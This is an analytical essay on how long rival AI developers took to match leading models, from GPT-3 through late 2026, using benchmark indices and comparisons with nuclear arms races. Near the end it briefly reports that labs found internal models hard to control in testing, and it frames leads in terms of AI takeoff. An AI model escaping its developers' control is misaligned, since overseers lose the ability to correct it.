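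Meta released the first open-weight match, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was a deliberate copy and scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, just close enough for Cottier to count it as equal. But researchers had to apply for the weights, and he estimated that only hundreds to thousands could get access. In November 2022, he was still 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download. By that stricter standard, the open-weight lag was more than 29 months.

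Cottier's study treats GLM-130B as the Chinese match for GPT-3. Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu announced it in August 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3, and Cottier thought it was probably the better model. In 2021, Huawei and Baidu announced Chinese-language models with more parameters than GPT-3, so the true lag may be shorter, but scores in different languages are hard to compare.

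Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimated that the final training run for GPT-3 cost OpenAI $12 million in compute, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to $49 million. Meta spent about $6 million in total two years later, partly because it had more efficient chips. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Training text was cheap by comparison, and developers had published most of the methods. EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study.

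These obstacles don't explain why DeepMind and Google were behind, since both had plenty of computers and engineers. Cottier thinks they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get larger. Once OpenAI had demonstrated this, they built their own, much as Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The demonstration probably mattered less for GPT-3 than for the bomb. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the same discovery within about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He warns that many of his estimates are very uncertain and that he generalised from a few cases.

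### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while the best language model from another developer had scored 70.7%.

Cottier had predicted, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would become more secretive, and OpenAI did. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute and the training method, and gives competition and safety as the reasons. But OpenAI did explain how it had predicted the model's performance in advance, using the formula

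L = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the compute used to train it, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI estimated from much smaller models. None of those models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the formula predicted GPT-4's error accurately. Competitors learned almost nothing about how to build GPT-4, but they got good evidence that spending far more on compute would produce better models.

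The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, can help date the first match for GPT-4. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced on 15 February 2024, scores 132.3, which suggests a lag of 11 months. But that score seems to be based mostly on versions that Google released in May and September, so the February date may be too early. Google also reported that an earlier model, Gemini Ultra, beat GPT-4 on most tests. It announced Ultra in December 2023 and released it the following February, also 11 months after GPT-4.

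A firmer date for a rival matching GPT-4 is 4 March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, just under 12 months after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.6. The difference between the two models' scores is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, so they were about equally capable.

The first public match for GPT-4 came after about 12 months, compared with 18 for GPT-3. The lag was shorter even though OpenAI had kept its methods secret and GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates.

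According to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. This was probably DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released on 7 May. Its score of 125.5 is slightly lower than GPT-4's, but Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal. DeepSeek published the weights, so this was also the first open-weight model to match GPT-4.

Other tests give a later date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on four benchmarks from that period. On these, no open-weight model matched even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, that December. These results would put the open-weight lag behind GPT-4 between 16 and 21 months.

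OpenAI had already improved on GPT-4 by the time the followers matched it. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* reports that in April 2024 the Chinese testing group SuperCLUE compared 32 models and found a significant gap between the best Chinese ones and GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4 from November 2023. This is consistent with a Chinese model matching the original GPT-4 a month later. A lag measures how long a rival takes to reach a fixed level, and the leader may be well past that level by then.

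### Release date and training date

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, according to the risk assessment attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Counting from the end of training rather than the release adds seven months to the time each rival took to match GPT-4.

| First match to GPT-4 | Months after release (March 2023) | Months after training (August 2022) |
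|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 12 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 14 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 | 23 |

The right-hand column probably overstates the followers' lag, because it compares the date OpenAI finished training with the dates its competitors released their models, and they presumably needed time for testing too. If Anthropic also waited seven months to release Claude 3 Opus, it finished training 12 months after OpenAI, which is the same as the lag between the two releases. The delay can vary a lot between developers (DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher), and most don't say when training ended.

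GPT-4 was not ready for customers in August 2022 either. OpenAI's page about the model, *GPT-4* (2023), mentions six months of work to make it safer. In the online discussion *Were OpenAI also, in theory, able to release sooner than they did*, one participant objects that only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, ended that summer. The participant argues that the rest took longer, citing the erratic behaviour in February 2023 of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4.

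But GPT-4 had most of its measurable ability before the later training. OpenAI found that it did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after that training. August 2022 is therefore a reasonable date for when OpenAI had a model that could get those scores, even if it couldn't yet sell it.

The better date depends on how the leader wants to use its lead. If it wants to win customers, its advantage starts at release. Bostrom was more concerned with a project that uses its own AI to speed up research, which it can do as soon as the model works. Before release, its competitors may not know they are behind, just as academic cryptographers didn't know about GCHQ's discovery.

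### o1

OpenAI's first reasoning models were o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and the full o1, announced that December. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It can check its work as it goes and try another approach if the first one fails. This takes more compute per question but greatly improves answers in mathematics, science and programming.

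OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for the good ones. It also published graphs showing that o1 scored higher when it had more of this training and when it had longer to think. It did not publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Competitors had other clues. Cloutier and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution, and to the company's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that plan ahead. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on how to get better answers by using more compute on each question.

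DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, on 20 January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they made it. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model the company had already trained, and first used it to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question with a known solution, such as a mathematics problem.
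2. A simple program rewards each answer for being correct and in the right format.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's own reward and divides the result by their standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the others earn nothing, and all have the right format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

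No one gave R1-Zero examples of good reasoning, but its answers grew longer during training and it began to check its own work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The team therefore made R1 by training the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applying reinforcement learning, training on about 800,000 selected examples and applying reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

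Guo and colleagues write that they did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models to the final phase of the base model's training. They acknowledge that some web pages they collected contained many answers generated by those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

Rivals had begun responding to o1 before R1's release. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, and Alibaba released a small open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, eight days later. In December, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and then an experimental reasoning version of it. But R1 was the first open-weight reasoning model that could compete with o1, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025).

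The lag again depends on the milestone.

| Milestone | First match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's reasoning model, of any strength | DeepSeek's preview of R1, November 2024 | 2 months after o1-preview |
| The index score of o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 3 months after o1-preview |
| Several benchmark scores that o1-preview was first to reach, by an open-weight model | R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months after o1-preview |
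| The index score of the full o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | just under 3 months after the full o1 |
| The index score of the full o1, by a Chinese model | updated R1, May 2025 | just under 6 months after the full o1 |

The figure of 4.3 months comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks. For most of them, it set a threshold every five percentage points. It then measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross.

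The other figures use Epoch AI's index and treat scores within a point of each other as equal, so they are sensitive to small differences. Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.1 points below o1-preview. A slightly wider margin would have counted it as a match and cut the lag to less than six weeks. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Gemini 2.0 Flash was a reasoning model, so a competitor could match o1-preview's overall score without copying the technique that made it new.

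DeepSeek's own results suggest that R1 matched the full o1 within a month and a half of OpenAI announcing it. The State of AI Report quotes scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on AIME, and 49.2% and 48.9% on a test of software repairs. But o1 remained ahead on other tests, and Cloutier and colleagues found R1 clearly behind on their own set. They count the updated R1 of May 2025 as the first open-weight match, 8.5 months after o1-preview, and add that nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work. That last claim is exaggerated, but a model can match another's test scores without being as useful.

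### Whether the lags shortened

The next table puts the episodes side by side, using public release or publication dates throughout.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1-preview (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest rival** | Gopher, 18 months | Claude 3 Opus, 12 months | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3 months |
| **First Chinese match** | GLM-130B, about 26 months | DeepSeek-V2, 14 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months |
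| **First open-weight match** | OPT-175B, 23 months | DeepSeek-V2, 14 months | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months |

Each lag is shorter than the last. Chinese and open-weight developers clearly caught up faster with o1-preview than with GPT-3, and using a different benchmark or date would not reverse that. The trend for the nearest rival is less certain. DeepMind had Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, so someone with access to both laboratories might have concluded that the lag grew between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

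Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They report that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. But they base this trend on one main comparison per era and use different benchmarks each time. By their own figures, an open-weight model took six months to match GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Opus 4.5.

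OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, is a stronger counterexample. OpenAI announced it in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025. No Chinese model had surpassed o3 by mid-December 2025, when Epoch AI's data end. The Chinese lag behind o3 was therefore at least eight months, about twice the lag behind o1-preview.

The lags have become shorter since GPT-3, but not steadily. The lag after o1-preview was probably short largely because DeepSeek could make R1 by further training a model it already had, whereas most competitors had to train a much larger model than before to match GPT-4. Countries that built hydrogen bombs could similarly use the reactors and laboratories from their atomic programmes.

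None of these rivals took as long to catch up as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. But the lags of 12 and 18 months are longer than the short lags on Bostrom's list and shorter than the long ones. If a takeoff lasted six months, a rival as close as Google was after o1-preview would begin its own takeoff before the leader finished, but one as far behind as Anthropic was after GPT-4 would not.

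## Gaps between AI developers measured in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 each give only one measurement of how long each kind of rival lagged behind. By 2025, developers were releasing strong models every few weeks and several organisations were testing most of them, so researchers could measure lags continually.

Estimates of the gap still range from two weeks to ten months, partly because people use "behind" for three different gaps: the leading developer's lead over its nearest rival, the American lead over China, and the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Bostrom's table covers the first.

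If the leader is an American company that keeps its weights private, its lead over its nearest rival is never longer than its lead over Chinese models or open-weight models, because a Chinese or open-weight model that catches up is itself a rival. So if open-weight models are four months behind, the company's lead over its nearest rival is at most four months, and probably less.

### From scores to dates

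A single benchmark is a poor basis for timing when a follower reaches the leader's score, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and the differences between them disappear. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *Rosetta Stone* is the nickname its researchers gave the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that

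expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the benchmarks overlap enough between models to estimate all the values together. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

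A follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag anyway: from the leading model that scored just above the follower, from the one that scored just below it, or from a smooth line through all the leaders' scores.

The gap for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, depends on how it is measured. The model came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3, which falls between the record-setting scores of GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2 on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6 on 5 March). It was 161 days behind the first and 133 days behind the second. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a gap of 156 days.

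A lag can also be dated either to when the leader reached a level or to when the follower matched it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and the first Chinese model to match it, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, came out six months later, in May 2026. The lag can be assigned to May, when China reached a level that was six months old, or to November, when China was six months from catching up, though nobody could have known that then.

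Governments and companies usually want the forward-looking gap, because they want to know how long today's leader will stay ahead. *How far behind are open models?* uses the backward-looking gap instead, because an average of recent forward-looking gaps has to leave out the leads that no follower has yet closed, and these include the longest. Leaving them out makes followers look closer than they are, as leaving out the Moon landing does in Bostrom's table.

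One data point for the study's backward-looking gap puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind the frontier, although the model was closer than that overall. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass a threshold that a closed model had passed ten months earlier, so the study recorded the full ten-month gap at Kimi K2.5's release date.

### The nearest rival

In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.45. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 23 days later, on 11 December, and scored 153.72. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.89, on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 14 days later, on 19 February, and scored 156.63.

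Both followers won by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 150.9 to 161.2 for GPT-5.2, so either model may have been better, or they may have been equal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.6 points lower. If scores within a point count as equal, OpenAI had no lead that day.

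The 14-day lag grew to 112 days in later versions of the index. Epoch AI kept adding benchmarks, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven new ones by early July. In the scores of 1 September, the 23-day lag between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is unchanged. But Gemini 3.1 Pro has dropped two points, to 154.6, and no longer reaches the score of GPT-5.3 Codex. The first rival that does is Claude Opus 4.8, on 28 May, 112 days after GPT-5.3 Codex.

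The table shows the lag, calculated from the September scores, for every model that set a record between March 2025 and April 2026. Only models from other companies count as rivals.

| Record-setting model | Release | First rival to equal its score | Lag in days | Lag if one point less is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | o3 | 16 | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | 84 |
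| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 | 29 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 | 70 |
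| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 47 |

The median lag is about 100 days with exact scores and about 52 days with the one-point allowance. The longest lag, 216 days for o3, is especially uncertain. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 0.13 points in September 2025. Google released a stronger system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, that August, but Epoch AI's October 2025 table has no score for it.

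The ten lags are not independent, because Gemini 3 Pro ended four of them on the same day. Even so, the longest is about seven months, and most are similar to the short lags for satellites and intercontinental missiles. All ten are much shorter than the three- to five-year lags for the bombs and the multiple-warhead missile.

Epoch AI also measured how long each model held the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months.

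The lead passed between companies less often than those figures suggest, because they count models rather than companies. The September data also contain 17 new leading models from Claude 3 Opus onwards, but eight of them replaced a model from the same company. From 16 April 2025 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI held the top score on all but 23 days. A company can therefore stay ahead of close rivals for more than a year, as long as it keeps releasing better models.

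Anthropic ended that run with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 1 September no other company had reached its score, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only 1.4 points lower. OpenAI then overtook Anthropic with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 against 164 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra was out by 23 October, so OpenAI took between 84 and 136 days to match Claude Fable 5.

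Different companies led in different subjects that autumn. Lee's breakdown gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Both companies had newer models by November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) lists it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two on the index. Neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on real work tasks, so a tie on the index doesn't mean two models are equally useful.

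### American and Chinese developers

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

| American model | First Chinese model to equal its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 6.0 months |
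| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 5.9 months |

The median of the five completed lags is 7.1 months, almost the same as Epoch AI's average. The lags seem to be getting shorter, but the completed ones alone make the decline look steadier than it was. In the last row, China had still not matched GPT-5.4 Pro after nearly six months, so that lag was certain to be longer than the one above it.

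Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap sharply. When it came out on 23 October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

Artificial Analysis has a second scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to place Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, which dates from 1 September. On that comparison, the Chinese lag is 52 days, about as long as the typical gap between the leader and its nearest rival.

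However, one release on one company's scale doesn't establish that the gap has closed. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Other estimates from 2026 are also longer than 52 days. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers one from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

Government testers have rated Chinese models less favorably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at the time, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

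A reader's comment below *How far behind are open models?* quotes CAISI's results for another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 46% of the puzzles, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek released its model 11 weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 came out and one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so its judgement deserves the same caution as the US Air Force's view of Chinese stealth aircraft. But its finding on hacking agrees with that of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but matched only the older Claude Opus 4.5 on longer ones, which simulate an attack on a whole network. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months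 behind.

### Closed and open-weight models

The Chinese gap and the open-weight gap can differ even for a single model, though people often treat them as the same because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October but did not publish the weights until 4 November, so the model's lag was 52 days as a Chinese model and 64 days as an open-weight one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind the closed frontier, according to Raschka. This put Amazon about three months behind a Chinese developer.

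For each open-weight model, Raschka takes the day its weights became public and looks back to the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. His lags at release vary a lot:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

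The first figure implies that Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o, which had come out 71 days earlier. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o took seven months to appear. Two reasonable sets of tests therefore give lags that differ by a factor of three.

After an open-weight model is released, the gap grows by one day each day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The average gap is therefore longer than the gap at release. If a better open-weight model came out every three months and each was 64 days behind at release, the average gap would be about 109 days.

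Epoch AI publishes this kind of average. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026 the figure was four months. It calculated the newer one as follows:

1. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. It generated many alternative sets of scores by drawing benchmark results at random from the real ones, with repeats, and estimating every model's capability again.
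3. It looked for the most recent leading model that the open-weight model beat in at least 5% of these sets, and counted the days since that model was the leader.
4. It averaged the result over all the days.

Under the 5% rule, an open-weight model can count as having caught up even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the average gap rose from four months to six. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, which supports the longer figure. Four months is therefore better understood as the shortest gap consistent with the uncertainty than as a central estimate.

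### Public and private tests

Developers can also improve their scores without making a model much more capable. If a benchmark's questions are public, they may end up in the training data, or the developer may adjust the model until it does well on them. This is much harder when the organisation behind the benchmark keeps the questions private.

*How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the growth of both gaps is some evidence that open-weight models really did fall further behind.

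Several biases may exaggerate the private gap:

- Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and faulty set-ups there can lower the scores.
- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them.
- The private questions of the ARC-AGI tests pass through closed developers' own servers during testing.
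- Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck.

The data also lacked test results for some models. The study used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge whether an untested model would probably have passed a threshold first, and the study's human investigators overruled some of those judgements.

Other biases make the gap look too small. Developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even if they never see the questions. Large closed developers also have more business customers and feedback from real use, so the researchers suspect, though they call this speculation, that open-weight models are further behind in practical work than on any of the tests. The gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is probably still the better guide to what a model can do on a new problem, even if it is somewhat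 too long.

Tests of particular skills give results in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. For hacking skills, it lists a gap of six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

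The growth in the gap since January 2025 may therefore have stopped during 2026. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is half his figure for R1. But the study of 17 benchmarks came out before that model and found its widest gap on private tests. A good score on a general index can't show whether that gap has also shrunk.

### Unreleased models

All these lags compare models that outsiders can test. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while its rival finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in May. Judged by release date, the rival is two months ahead, even though it finished its model two months later.

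Something like this may have happened in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own and that partner organisations were using it before its public release. AISI counted the jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen. The September index has no score for Mythos Preview, so OpenAI appears as the leader from 23 April until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic might have led earlier if the index had included Mythos Preview.

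The difference between public and internal models seems to have grown since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did, Chinese and open-weight developers could catch up with American ones on public scores while the real gap widened. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

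Outsiders have no scores for these internal models, but both companies have published mathematical results that they obtained with AI. Twice in the autumn of 2026, they solved the same famous problem at nearly the same time.

The first was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation produced by AI, with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which dates the core algorithm to 16 October and credits it to an internal Claude model that had no human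 input.

On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers. Both came with versions for proof-checking software. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

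| Result | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Core algorithm found 16 October, published in October | Published 26 October |
| Proof of VP ≠ VNP | Published 23 November | Published 23 November, after Anthropic |

These coincidences are good evidence that neither company was years ahead of the other in mathematics. Researchers had worked on both problems for decades, so two systems of very different strength would be unlikely to solve both in the same few weeks. Neither company seems to have needed the other's announcement. Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published. For VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI would have had only hours after seeing Anthropic's proof to find a proof and have a computer check it. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form, which Anthropic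 presented as an impressive feat when it announced the model.

The close publication dates are much weaker evidence that the internal models were only days apart. A company can hold back a result until it learns that a rival is close, so two companies may publish within days of each other even if one made its discovery much earlier. They may also have used very different amounts of computing power or human guidance. Solving the same problem shows only that both models passed the same threshold, and one may still be much more capable than the other.

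OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by 26 October, so it was at most ten days behind Anthropic on that problem. But it may have been ahead by any amount, because it could have found its algorithm weeks or months before publishing it, much as GCHQ had a practical public-key cipher for years before anyone outside the agency knew. For VP ≠ VNP, both companies published on the same date, which sets no firm limit on either one's lead.

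## Why followers caught up faster in AI than in the bomb races

The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the American atomic bomb. In 2025 and 2026, the nearest rival usually took two or three months to match the leading AI model, and Chinese developers took about seven. Several differences between the technologies could explain this, and they imply different things about future leads. If rivals keep up by copying a product, the leader can lengthen its lead by not selling it, but that won't help much if they keep up because they have nearly as many chips.

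### Inputs for sale

The Soviet Union had to find its own uranium and build its own reactors and separation plants. An AI developer needs enormous numbers of chips and the electricity to run them, but it can get both by renting from a cloud provider. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

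Some of these providers compete with their customers. Google and SpaceX both have their own frontier models, and SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. During the war, by contrast, Groves bought up almost all the known uranium to keep it from other countries.

No AI company has cornered the supply of chips in this way. The top developers leave much of the world's AI computing power to others, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A developer with enough money can therefore increase its computing power faster than the world's total supply grows. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

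Renting computing power saves time only while there is spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If spare capacity ran out, a follower might have to wait for construction, as the Soviet bomb programme did.

American export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can get. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese developers have also trailed the leader by several months more than its American rivals have. This longer lag is some of the best evidence that access to chips matters, although the two groups also differ in other ways, such as salaries and customers.

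### Papers and people

Publishing methods helps followers, but it can't be the main reason the lags shortened. OpenAI was much more secretive about GPT-4 than about GPT-3, yet a rival publicly matched GPT-4 sooner.

Ideas also spread through people. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a culture in Silicon Valley where researchers discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends. Chinese companies share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's work. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, which the Manhattan Project's security officers tried hard to prevent.

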